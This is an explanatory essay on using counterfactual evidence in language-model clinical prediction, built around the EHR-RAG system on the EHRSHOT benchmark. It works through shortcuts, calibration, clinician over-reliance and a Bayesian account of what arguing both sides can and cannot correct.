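# Counterfactual evidence as a check on over-reliance on language models in clinical prediction: what it can and cannot guard against

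## Clinical prediction, shortcuts and the meanings of "counterfactual"

Clinical prediction means estimating from a patient's record whether a particular outcome is present or will occur by a given time. For example, a hospital might want to know on a patient's first evening whether they will stay a week or longer, or at discharge whether they are likely to have a heart attack within the year. Statistical models have made such predictions for decades, usually with a separate model for each outcome, trained on past patients whose outcomes were known. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models because a single model can read a record as text, predict outcomes it wasn't specifically trained to predict, and give written reasons.

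Some of these systems use counterfactual evidence, which here means evidence in the patient's record that the predicted outcome will not occur. The model makes a case for the outcome and a separate case against it, then compares the two. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) describes one such system and says its design "mitigates confirmation bias and spurious correlations". The paper also favours written reasons on the grounds that they make a model more trustworthy for clinicians making decisions. But whether the model predicts better and whether clinicians rely on its predictions more wisely are separate questions, and a good result on one may not settle the other.

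### What the model reads

A structured health record is a list of timed events. Each event has a code for a diagnosis, drug, procedure or test, a time, and often a value with its unit. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark (a shared set of data and tasks on which researchers compare methods) with the records of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients, which contain 41.6 million events. The average patient has 6,174 events, and the longest record has 199,913. The benchmark leaves out doctors' written notes, so a model's input can include a test order but not the doctor's written reasons for it.

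Each of the benchmark's 15 tasks specifies an outcome, a moment of prediction and a time limit. For long hospital stays, the model predicts at 11:59 pm on the day of admission whether the patient will stay at least seven days. For heart attacks, it predicts at 11:59 pm on the day of discharge whether the patient will have a first diagnosis within a year. For anemia, it predicts the grade of the next blood result, from normal to severe, immediately before the result arrives. The model may use only what was in the record at the moment of prediction, since later entries could reveal the outcome.

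Before a language model can read such a record, a program writes each event as a line of text. In Cao and colleagues' template, a blood pressure reading becomes a date and time, the word "measurement", the name of the reading and its value. The model receives these lines with the question and a definition of the possible answers. Other researchers train the model further on written-out records, or use it only as an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers for a separate predictor. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) cites a further-trained model that beat a specialised medical model on disease and readmission prediction, and an encoder that matched or exceeded models built for health records.

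A language model can take in only so much text at once, and thousands of event lines soon exceed that limit. The crude remedy is to truncate the record. Cao and colleagues' simplest comparison method keeps only the latest 1,000 events, which would discard about five sixths of the record for a patient with the average number. Alternatively, a retrieval program can cut the record into chunks of 100 lines, score each chunk for closeness in meaning to the question, and pass the best few to the model. The results then depend on how the search is worded. A search worded around complications returns lines about complications, and a search for counterfactual evidence tries to bring in lines that the first search misses.

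### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the outcome in some data but fails when the hospital, population or recording habits change. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical case, from the mid-1990s. Researchers on a large project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of their methods produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

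Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in the data, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. But a rule that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk could have kept these patients out of hospital if it had guided admissions, when their survival depended on being there. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the team declined to try them on patients. If the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could look inside them to see what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They found the asthma pattern again, along with an apparent benefit from chronic lung disease and from a history of chest pain, for which they suspect the same explanation.

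Whether such a pattern does harm depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they now get, while an admitting doctor is deciding whether they get that care. A high score on past records cannot rule out the fault, because the outcomes in those records already include the effect of care.

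Recording habits can mislead in a similar way. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied what predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each laboratory test, they compared the predictive value of the result with that of the order's timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test). Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. Patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the 93.0% and 91.4% for those with abnormally low and high counts at 4 pm. Doctors mostly see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test reflects the doctor's concern about the patient.

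Agniel and colleagues treat the timing of tests as real information, not noise, which a model can use if it accounts for it explicitly. But testing habits differ. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of time-of-day patterns in hospital data, describes staff who collect routine samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A model that had learned to treat a 4 am test as a bad sign would raise false alarms on such a ward. Language models could learn the same shortcut, since the template described above prints the time on every line.

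A language model can also rely on shortcuts without being fitted to a hospital's data. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, gave discharge summaries to LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases for which they judged gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. They then swapped a single gender word and left the clinical evidence unchanged. Depending on the disease, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, most often for high blood pressure. These rates are for one small model and are weak evidence of how often a much larger one would change its answer.

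### Base rate, calibration and Macro-F1

The base rate is the share of patients who have the outcome. In the test portion of EHRSHOT it is 25% for a long stay (552 of 2,195 labels), 12% for readmission within 30 days (260 of 2,189) and 7% for a heart attack (144 of 2,127). How far anyone should trust an alert depends on the base rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert tool used at hundreds of US hospitals. The tool detected 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, but 12% of its alerts were right. Those figures imply that about 66 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, which means about 22 correct alerts and 159 false ones per 1,000 patients. If 250 in 1,000 had sepsis and the tool detected cases and raised false alerts at the same rates, 39%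 of its alerts would be right.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance of a long stay, about 80 of them should stay long; if only 55 do, the model is overconfident. Good calibration alone is not very useful. A model that gave every patient a 7% risk of heart attack would be nearly perfectly calibrated on EHRSHOT but would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Poor calibration is hard to notice at the bedside because, as Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

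Macro-F1 scores the final yes-or-no answers. For each outcome class, F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), and Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes. Suppose that 7 of 100 patients will have a heart attack. One model always predicts no, and another correctly flags 4 of the 7 but raises 5 false alarms.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, no heart attack | F1, heart attack | Macro-F1 |
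|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 93% | 96.4% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Catches 4 of 7, with 5 false alarms | 92% | 95.7% | 50.0% | 72.8% |

Accuracy slightly favours the useless model, while Macro-F1 shows that it is useless. In practice, one of the comparison methods that Cao and colleagues tested on heart attack prediction, which sampled the record at random, reached 89.21% accuracy without one correct warning, and its Macro-F1 was 47.15%. But Macro-F1 ignores stated confidence, and within a class it gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, which few cardiologists would accept.

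### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, including giving up a correct judgement of one's own. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the narrower tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other information. A doctor can over-rely on a model without showing automation bias, for example by checking its long argument carefully and still being persuaded of a false conclusion.

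Clinicians can err by following bad advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Sánchez reports an experiment on each kind of error. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. In the second, ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they found a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments used far more errors than a working system would make, so they show that the effects exist but not how large they are in a clinic.

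A safeguard against bad advice may not help when the system gives no advice. If a system provides explanations only with its alerts, the clinician has no explanation to check for patients it doesn't flag.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use "counterfactual" to mean evidence for the opposite outcome, an altered case, or a causal claim about what would have happened to a particular patient. One patient from Cao and colleagues' case study can illustrate the differences. She was 56, with diabetes, high blood pressure and severe obesity. At 8 pm on 5 December 2014, she came out of surgery to clip a brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, that had bled eight days earlier. The task was to predict, at 11:59 pm, whether she would stay seven days or more. She went home the next day.

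In the sense that systems like EHR-RAG use, counterfactual evidence is whatever in her record pointed to a short stay. She was fully conscious 75 minutes after the operation, her blood pressure held without drugs to raise it, and the acidity of her blood moved most of the way back to normal within two hours. The difficulty of the surgery, the ventilator and her other illnesses pointed to a longer stay. Using both sets of evidence, EHR-RAG correctly predicted a short stay, whereas truncation and ordinary retrieval had both led to the wrong answer. All the evidence on both sides describes her actual condition rather than a hypothetical one.

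An altered case is a copy of a patient's record with one or a few facts changed, which a tester gives to the same model. The prediction should stay the same if the tester changes "female" to "male", but it should change if the tester replaces full consciousness with deep coma. The test shows how the model responds to the change, so the altered record doesn't have to match a real patient.

A causal claim is about whether the woman herself would still have gone home the next day if the hospital had not monitored her in intensive care. Her record cannot show this, because it covers only what did happen. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, set out the formal procedure in three steps: infer the unobserved factors specific to the case from what happened, change the fact in question, and predict the result with those factors held fixed. Suppose that a complication adds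 four days to any stay and that the rest of the stay depends on the patient. A patient who had the complication and stayed six days would then have stayed two days without it. This calculation requires knowing the effect of the complication itself. A plain comparison of patients with and without the complication may give a number other than four, since the groups can differ in other ways.

In *Counterfactual diagnosis*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) ask how likely it is that curing a disease would remove a given symptom. They contrast this causal question with the probability that the patient has the disease. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, because many elderly smokers do. But curing it would probably leave all three symptoms in place, and angina is the better diagnosis.

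Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. EHR-RAG's correct answer for the woman with the aneurysm shows that it found good evidence for a short stay, but not that it would have made the same prediction for a man with identical readings. The gender swaps by Sakib and colleagues are a reason to check. Even if the prediction stayed the same under every such swap, that would not establish what intensive care did for her. She recovered smoothly while receiving intensive care, so treating her recovery as a reason to withhold it from the next patient would repeat the asthma mistake. A search for counterfactual evidence can even contribute to that mistake. If it had ranked evidence by how past pneumonia patients fared, it would have listed asthma among the reasons to expect survival.

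## How a model is made to argue both sides

### "Consider the opposite" in psychology and medicine

Psychologists tested the advice to argue against oneself long before anyone gave it to a language model. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases have the same cause, a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. In both, getting participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people probably think they are already being fair, but looking for reasons they might be wrong gives them a specific task.

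The reason the instruction works is less clear. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* gives two possible explanations. People with two opposed possibilities in mind may choose a position between them, or thinking of alternatives may make them less certain, so that they settle on a middle position. Either way, their judgement becomes more moderate, which helps if their first view was too extreme but can hurt if it was right.

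The emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued for similar habits in diagnosis. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, he held that doctors need to know the common biases, notice when one is at work, decide to step in, and apply a rule in place of their intuitive response. Considering the opposite is one such rule. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends it specifically against confirmation bias, in which a doctor gives more weight to evidence for the leading diagnosis than to evidence against it. Cao and colleagues cite Croskerry when they argue that reasoning along a single path can lead to biased or overconfident conclusions.

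Trials with doctors and medical students give only modest support to the advice to consider the opposite. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, whose O stands for "Opposite". They randomly assigned volunteers to solve ten short cases, each written to trigger a bias, with or without the checklist. Volunteers got an average of 2.8 cases right with the checklist and 3.1 without it. About three quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 instead of the planned 168. Even so, the upper end of the confidence interval is a benefit of less than half a case in ten, and the researchers had hoped for about one. The checklist also combined several prompts, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of considering the opposite.

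In separate interviews with 20 doctors and students, O'Sullivan and Schofield found that people liked the checklist. Many who had answered wrongly made safer plans after considering the opposite, although their diagnoses did not necessarily improve. This helps doctors, who can order another test or ask the patient to come back, but a model that outputs only yes or no cannot hedge in this way.

Other results are mixed. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated that such tools bring small improvements. The experiment in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found no improvement. Any method of raising doubts also risks what its researchers call "backfiring", in which someone gives up a correct first diagnosis for a wrong one.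 In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, an experiment on skin lesions, structured reflection made students more accurate but barely changed their confidence, so their calibration did not improve.

### Searching for each side's evidence

EHR-RAG turns the advice into a fixed procedure. Cao and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 30 January 2026 and do not seem to have revised it since. They call the relevant part dual-path evidence retrieval and reasoning. A program searches the patient's record, and a single language model does all the reasoning, with different instructions at each step.

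The procedure starts with a pair of queries, which Cao and colleagues wrote for each task. For long stays, the first is "clinical factors and events associated with prolonged hospital stay", and the second replaces "prolonged" with "short". Programs that rank text by closeness in meaning often handle opposites and negation badly, so two queries that differ by one word may well return many of the same lines. For heart attacks, the second query is for factors "indicating absence of acute myocardial infarction", so it still names the disease.

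Each search covers the non-numerical events, such as diagnoses and procedures, in chunks of 100 lines. The program picks out the 100 chunks closest in meaning to the query, then scores each of them again:

score = 0.75 × closeness in meaning + 0.25 × timing

timing = the larger of exp(−a/180) and exp(−b/3,650)

Here a is the number of days between the chunk and the moment of prediction, and b is the number of days between the first entry in the record and the chunk. Timing is therefore near 1 for very recent events and for the earliest ones, and lower in between. Cao and colleagues chose this shape because the onset of a disease can matter as much as recent events. Suppose one chunk is from yesterday, with a closeness of 0.6, and another is a year old and far from the start of the record, with a closeness of 0.7. The first scores about 0.70 and the second about 0.56, so the more recent chunk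 ranks higher even though it matches the query less closely.

The program keeps the five best chunks. The model reads them and either replies that the evidence is enough or writes a new query for something important that is missing. The new query can have at most 15 words, must concern a single clinical aspect, must differ from every earlier query, and must not mention the outcome. The program adds the new results to the earlier ones, removes duplicates and sorts everything by time. Each path gets up to three rounds, for a maximum of about 1,500 lines. These later queries probably account for most of the difference between the two paths, since the model can tailor them to the patient.

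The program handles numbers separately because a search by meaning is poor at telling a dangerous potassium level from a normal one. It groups the readings by type, such as blood pressure, and finds the 30 types whose names best match the task. The model narrows these to the 10 most informative, and the program keeps the five latest readings of each. Both paths receive the same readings, up to 50 in total, so neither can leave out a blood result that weakens its argument at the search stage, although it can still ignore the result when it argues.

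### Two advocates and a judge

Cao and colleagues next have the model write two arguments. Let T⁺ be the lines found by the search for the outcome, T⁻ the lines found by the search against it, and N the shared numerical readings. Then:

h⁺ = M(T⁺ ∪ N)

h⁻ = M(T⁻ ∪ N)

M is the language model, and the symbol ∪ means that the program pools the evidence. Cao and colleagues call h⁺ and h⁻ hypotheses, but each is really a written argument, like an advocate's speech. The final step gives both arguments to the same model in the role of judge, together with all the evidence:

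E = T⁺ ∪ T⁻ ∪ N

ŷ = D(E, h⁺, h⁻)

D is the model's final decision, and ŷ is the predicted answer. The judge has E as well as the two arguments, so it can in principle check an advocate's claim against the record.

One advocate is prompted to assume that the patient will have a long stay, use only strong and direct evidence for that outcome, and disregard anything that points the other way. The other is given the same instructions for a short stay. An advocate that has no strong evidence must state that its case is weak. Without this last instruction, the judge would always receive two confident arguments, even when the patient's record pointed overwhelmingly one way.

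The instruction to admit weakness has a limited effect because the advocate is not allowed to consider contrary evidence. It can report that it found little evidence for its side, but not that it found strong evidence that something else cancels out. For example, an advocate that cited asthma as a reason to expect a pneumonia patient to survive would have no reason to ask whether intensive care explained the link between asthma and survival. Only the judge would be in a position to notice the problem, and the judge is the same model with the same background knowledge, so a misconception that misled the advocate could also mislead the judge.

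In deliberate reflection, by contrast, a doctor takes one diagnosis at a time and tries to refute it before going on to the next (*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*). As part of this, the doctor lists the symptoms that the patient should have if the diagnosis were right but doesn't. EHR-RAG has no such step. Its search can only return lines that exist, and a missing symptom usually has no line. The benchmark also leaves out the doctor's notes, which would normally record that a patient had no chest pain.

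The judge reads both arguments, compares the strength, directness and relevance of the evidence on each side, and chooses the answer that fits best. If the two sides are roughly balanced, or both are weak, it must choose the negative outcome, on the assumption that a patient doesn't have a condition unless there is strong evidence for it. A person who considers the opposite may settle on an intermediate view, but the judge must give a single label, so this rule decides the close cases and affects which kind of error the system makes. The judge is told to give reasons and an answer, but not a probability. The argument for the outcome always comes first, and Cao and colleagues do not report whether swapping the order would change any predictions.

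### Leanings written into the instructions

The judge gets an extra instruction for three of the four tasks. The table lists these instructions alongside how common each outcome is in the EHRSHOT test set.

| Task | Share with the outcome | Extra instruction to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 25% | None |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12% | Answer no unless there is clear, strong evidence specific to the patient |
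| Heart attack within a year | 7% | Answer yes on any reasonable evidence specific to the patient, and when uncertain |
| Anemia | 13% (any grade) | When uncertain, choose one of the two middle grades |

The prompt explains the readmission instruction by saying that readmission is uncommon. Heart attacks are even less common, yet the judge has to lean the other way on them, probably because missing a heart attack is worse than raising a false alarm. That policy is sensible, but people chose it in advance, and the model did not arrive at it by weighing the evidence. The heart attack instruction also conflicts with the general rule, which requires a no when the two sides balance. The instruction favors a yes in that case, and the model has to reconcile the two somehow.

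These lines make it harder to say what the two-sided argument contributes. The published prompt for the comparison methods has neither the default rule nor a place for the extra instructions. It only instructs the model to make the best-supported prediction from the available evidence. If EHR-RAG predicts heart attacks better, some of the difference could come from one sentence that the other methods' prompts could also have included.

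Anemia fits the procedure badly. Wornow and colleagues define its four grades by the amount of hemoglobin in the blood: normal at 120 grams per litre or more, mild from 110 to 120, moderate from 70 to 110, and severe below 70. EHR-RAG makes only two searches, one for factors relevant to the severity of anemia and one for factors indicating no anemia. If a patient's next result will be either 105 or 115, the model has to choose between moderate and mild anemia, but no advocate argues for mild against moderate. The advocate for the outcome has to assume a "positive" label, but three of the four labels are positive, and the paper does not specify which one the advocate should argue for.

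The label wording adds to the difficulty, because Cao and colleagues describe the four grades to the model as low, medium, high and abnormal, where "low" means normal blood. A clinician could easily take "low" to mean low hemoglobin, which indicates anemia. The judge must also choose normal when the sides balance and a middle grade when it is uncertain. A better design would have one advocate for each grade, or would ask in turn whether hemoglobin will fall below 120, 110 and 70. Despite these flaws in the design, removing the dual-path component reduced performance more on anemia than on the other task where Cao and colleagues tested its removal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the additional searching and reasoning rather than from a contest between two outcomes.

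### The aneurysm patient

Cao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the woman who had a brain aneurysm. The aneurysm bled on 27 November, and she went home the next day. She returned on 4 December for the planned operation and came out of surgery the next evening. GPT-5 made its prediction four hours later.

The three searches on the path for a long stay concerned two complications that doctors fear after such a bleed, narrowing of the brain's arteries and a build-up of fluid in the brain, and the drain that surgeons insert to relieve the build-up. None of the searches established that she had any of these problems. So the advocate cited the difficulty of the operation, the ventilator, her other illnesses, the close monitoring, her smoking and the fact that patients usually spend five to seven days in intensive care after this surgery. It also cited the high carbon dioxide and acidity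 of her blood, which had a pH of 7.24, and said that these problems typically last three to five days.

The path for a short stay searched for signs that she was ready to leave: discharge home without complications, discharge planning, and walking without help. Its advocate cited her quick return to full consciousness, her steady blood pressure, her normal kidney function and blood clotting, and the fact that the anesthetic had almost worn off after 42 minutes. It also cited her blood gases as a sign of quick recovery, because within two hours the pH had risen to 7.34 and the carbon dioxide was falling.

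The judge treated the surgery and her other illnesses as reasons for concern. But it gave more weight to her quick recovery, the lack of documented complications, her early discharge in November and the operation having been planned, so it predicted a short stay.

Cao and colleagues explain the errors of the two one-sided methods differently. They say the method that read only the latest part of the record had the same clinical data, but gave too much weight to the difficult operation and her other illnesses and too little to her recovery. Ordinary retrieval, they say, used a query slanted towards complications, returned material about risk, and treated the usual stay of five to seven days as a rule. If the first explanation is right, the instruction to argue for a short stay made the difference, not the search, because the method already had the evidence it needed. But both explanations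 rest on what the model wrote, which may not be what led to its answers.

The judge missed some weak points in the evidence for a short stay. Many complications take longer than four hours after an operation to appear, so the judge gave their absence too much weight. Patients also very rarely go home the day after an aneurysm bleeds. The November entry, which the judge treated as a sign that this patient recovers fast, could reflect a transfer to another hospital or the way the hospital recorded the visit, and nobody can tell without the doctors' notes.

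The case study is also inconsistent. In one passage, the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard measure of consciousness, dips to 14 after the anesthetic and then rises to the full 15. In another, it is 15 at 9:15 pm and falls to 14 at 10 pm, probably because of painkillers. The change is small, but the argument for a short stay depends on her improving steadily, which she does only in the first version. Cao and colleagues also list "home discharge orders" among the search results. If the program used only entries from before midnight, these orders most likely belong to an earlier stay. They also describe ordinary retrieval as returning "articles" on complications, although the benchmark contains coded events, not articles. Their account is best read as a loose summary of what the system did.

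Cao and colleagues call the case representative, but they selected it and offer it only as an illustration. It shows that the procedure can work as they intended, because the second path produced reasons for a short stay that the other methods had missed or undervalued, and the judge acted on them. One case cannot show how often this happens. The researchers also ran GPT-5 at a setting that lets its answers vary between runs, and they do not say whether it would give the same answer about this woman again.

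Her outcome was also the easy one to predict. Three quarters of the test labels for the long-stay task are short stays, so a program that always answered "short" would have been correct about her, and EHR-RAG's default rule also favors that answer. A patient who looked just as well at midnight but stayed for two weeks would be a much harder test, because the system would search for reasons to expect an early discharge, find plenty, and still have to predict a long stay. Cao and colleagues describe no such patient, and their section on failures covers only the other two methods.

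## What probability theory says the method can correct

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows which errors a search for opposing evidence could correct if the model carried out every step perfectly. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that an outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% risk, for example, means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

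How much a finding should change the odds depends on its likelihood ratio. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define this as the probability of the finding in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who don't. In their example, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years, compared with 1.4% of patients without the disease, which gives a ratio of about 20. A ratio above 1 favors the disease, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 carries no information. The rule is then:

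odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A person with a 10% risk has odds of 0.11. If that person turns out to have smoked this heavily, the odds rise to about 2.3, a probability of 69%.

### Evidence left out

An invented patient has a 20% risk of a long hospital stay before anyone looks at the details. The record contains two findings that point to a long stay, with ratios of 4 and 2, and two that point to a short one, with ratios of 0.2 and 0.5. If the findings are independent, which they often aren't in practice, their ratios multiply.

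| Evidence used | Combined ratio | Odds of a long stay | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Findings for a long stay | 8 | 2 | 67% |
| Findings against | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2% |
| All four | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% |

A model that found only the evidence for a long stay would put the risk at 67%, when the whole record supports 17%. The method can correct this kind of error, which comes from leaving out relevant evidence. The second search may find evidence that the first one missed, or the second argument may make the model use findings that it already had but did not use.

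But multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a perfect reasoner with all four findings would reach 17% without constructing an argument. The benefit depends on how badly the ordinary method neglects the evidence on one side, and it should shrink as models get better at reading whole records.

The calculation also needs the starting odds, which neither advocate supplies. The combined ratio of 0.8 means that the evidence on the two sides nearly cancels out. A judge that treated 0.8 as the final odds would put the risk at 44%, ignoring that most patients go home within a week. EHR-RAG's judge doesn't receive the base rate as a number or calculate ratios. Bayes' rule gives the best estimate such a judge could make from the evidence, and the judge's actual estimate may be far from it.

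### Shortcuts on both sides

Suppose the same patient also had a blood test at 4 am, and the model gives this a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a long stay. That would be correct at a hospital where 30% of long-stay patients and 10% of the others have such a test. But staff at this patient's hospital take blood from everyone before the morning round, so the true ratio is 1. The mistake triples the odds from 0.2 to 0.6, which raises the estimated probability of a long stay from 17% to 38%.

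Arguing for a short stay does not expose this mistake. The opposing advocate can offer more signs of a good recovery, and each will lower the estimate, but the odds will still be three times too high because the model gives the test too much weight. Signs of recovery have no bearing on how the hospital schedules its blood samples. Someone would have to give the model information about the routine, or compare how often long-stay and short-stay patients at this hospital have a 4 am test.

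The second side does reduce the error. With the shortcut and only the findings for a long stay, the model would estimate 86%, which is much further from the truth than 38%. So the method can improve predictions without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut.

Likelihood ratios do vary in this way. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* lists the setting, earlier tests and the patient's age and sex among the things that change them. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, give the example of a urine dipstick for diagnosing infection. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 among patients whose symptoms made infection seem unlikely, but 1.6 among those whose symptoms already suggested it.

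The search for opposing evidence can also introduce new shortcuts. For the aneurysm patient, one query on the short-stay path was about social work and discharge planning, and the model's rationale was that early planning makes a short stay easier. But some hospitals start discharge planning for every patient on admission, and there an entry about it has a ratio of 1. If social workers mainly see patients with complicated needs, their involvement may even point to a longer stay. Suppose the invented patient's record has a routine planning entry and the model gives it a ratio of 0.4. Without the blood test, the estimate then falls from 17% to 7%.

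With both shortcuts, the estimate would be 19%, which is close to the right answer only because the two mistakes happen to largely cancel out. They would stop canceling out at a hospital where only one of the habits differed.

Cao and colleagues claim that the method mitigates confirmation bias and spurious correlations. Bayes' rule supports only the claim about confirmation bias, because a second search can supply neglected evidence but can't correct the weight that the model gives to a spurious correlation.

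### Overlapping findings

You can multiply the likelihood ratios of two findings only if the findings are conditionally independent. For a long stay, this means that patients with one finding are no more or less likely to have the other, both among patients who will stay long and among those who won't. Newman and Kohn give an example where this condition fails, using data on 5,556 fetuses whose mothers had been referred for a test for chromosome disorders. A thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck had a ratio of 7.0 for Down syndrome, and a missing nasal bone had a ratio of 27.8. Multiplying them gives about 194, which would raise a 6% risk to 92.5%. But when they counted the fetuses with both signs, the ratio was only 68.8, which raises the risk to 81%. Some healthy fetuses probably show both signs because they develop slowly.

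Hospital records contain many such overlaps. For example, a patient who recovers well from an anesthetic is awake, breathes without help and answers questions. An advocate can list these as three reasons to expect a short stay, although they largely reflect the same fact. If the invented patient's two reassuring findings overlapped completely, so that the weaker one added nothing, their combined ratio would be 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the risk would be 29% instead of 17%. The judge's instructions don't include checking for overlap.

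Both advocates may also cite the same finding, as they did with the aneurysm patient's blood gases, which were poor at first and then improved. Under Bayes' rule, the series of readings as a whole has a single likelihood ratio, so it favors one side or neither. A judge that let the two mentions cancel out would discard any information in the readings.

Even accurate arguments can mislead if each side gets the same amount of space. Suppose a record contains six independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 and three with a ratio of 0.5. Together they have a ratio of 8, which raises a 20% risk to 67%. If each advocate presents only its best three, the findings cancel out and the estimate stays at 20%. EHR-RAG gives both paths the same search limits, so this could happen when a long record has much more evidence on one side than the limits allow.

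### Errors that both sides share

A second opinion is most valuable when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak test eventually gives the right diagnosis if the results are conditionally independent. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, positive correlation is more plausible when the same test is repeated.

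The review's example is a stool test for bowel cancer, which was positive for 9 of 10 people with cancer and 129 of 1,299 people without it. A person with one positive result therefore had a 6.5% chance of cancer. A second positive result would raise that chance to about 39% if the second test were independent of the first, but would leave it at 6.5% if the second test always repeated the first result.

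In EHR-RAG, the advocates and the judge are the same model, so if the long-stay advocate cites a 4 am blood test and the judge accepts it, their agreement may add no evidence. Cao and colleagues tested three models, but used one model for every role in each run. Using different models for the roles might reduce shared errors, although models trained on much of the same text would probably still share some.

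A clinician who reads the arguments can make the same kind of mistake. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calculated the likelihood ratios implied by practitioners' estimates before and after a test result. For a positive exercise stress test, their median estimates implied a ratio of 21 for poor blood supply to the heart, but the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. A ratio of 21 would raise a patient's risk from 20% to 84%, while the supported ratios would raise it to at most 40%.

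### Gaps, wrong entries and arguments on demand

A missing record entry can be evidence, but its value depends on why it is missing. Suppose that by midnight 30% of long-stay patients have a complication, compared with 2% of the others. If doctors have checked a patient and found none, the likelihood ratio for a long stay is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. If only half of all complications have been recorded by midnight, the ratio for a record without one is 0.85/0.99, or about 0.86. If no complication could have been recorded yet, the ratio is 1. A model that treats "not recorded" as "absent" will therefore be too confident of a short stay, as the judge may have been with the aneurysm patient four hours after surgery.

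Wrong entries also weaken evidence. If 40% of long-stay patients and 10% of short-stay patients have a diagnosis, its ratio is 4. If staff mistakenly enter its code for 5% of the patients who don't have it, the ratio for the code falls to about 3. Both advocates draw on the same record, so their disagreement will expose a wrong entry only if something else in the record contradicts it.

Another difficulty is that a language model can argue for almost anything on request. Suppose it can write a persuasive case for a long stay for 95% of patients who stay long and 90% of those who don't. The existence of such a case then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which raises a 20% risk of a long stay to 21%. Any real information has to come from the findings the argument cites.

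The instruction to admit a weak case could make the arguments more informative. If the long-stay advocate admitted a weak case for 10% of patients who stayed long and 40% of those who didn't, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lower a 20% risk of a long stay to about 6%. Cao and colleagues don't report how often the advocates made such admissions, or whether the admissions matched the patients' outcomes.

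### When to answer yes

Whether the system should answer yes or no depends on the harm of each kind of error as well as the probability of the outcome, so even a correct probability isn't enough to decide. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm and the outcome has probability p, answering no has an expected harm of 10p and answering yes has an expected harm of 1 − p. Yes is the better answer when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). More generally, if a missed case is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(k + 1).

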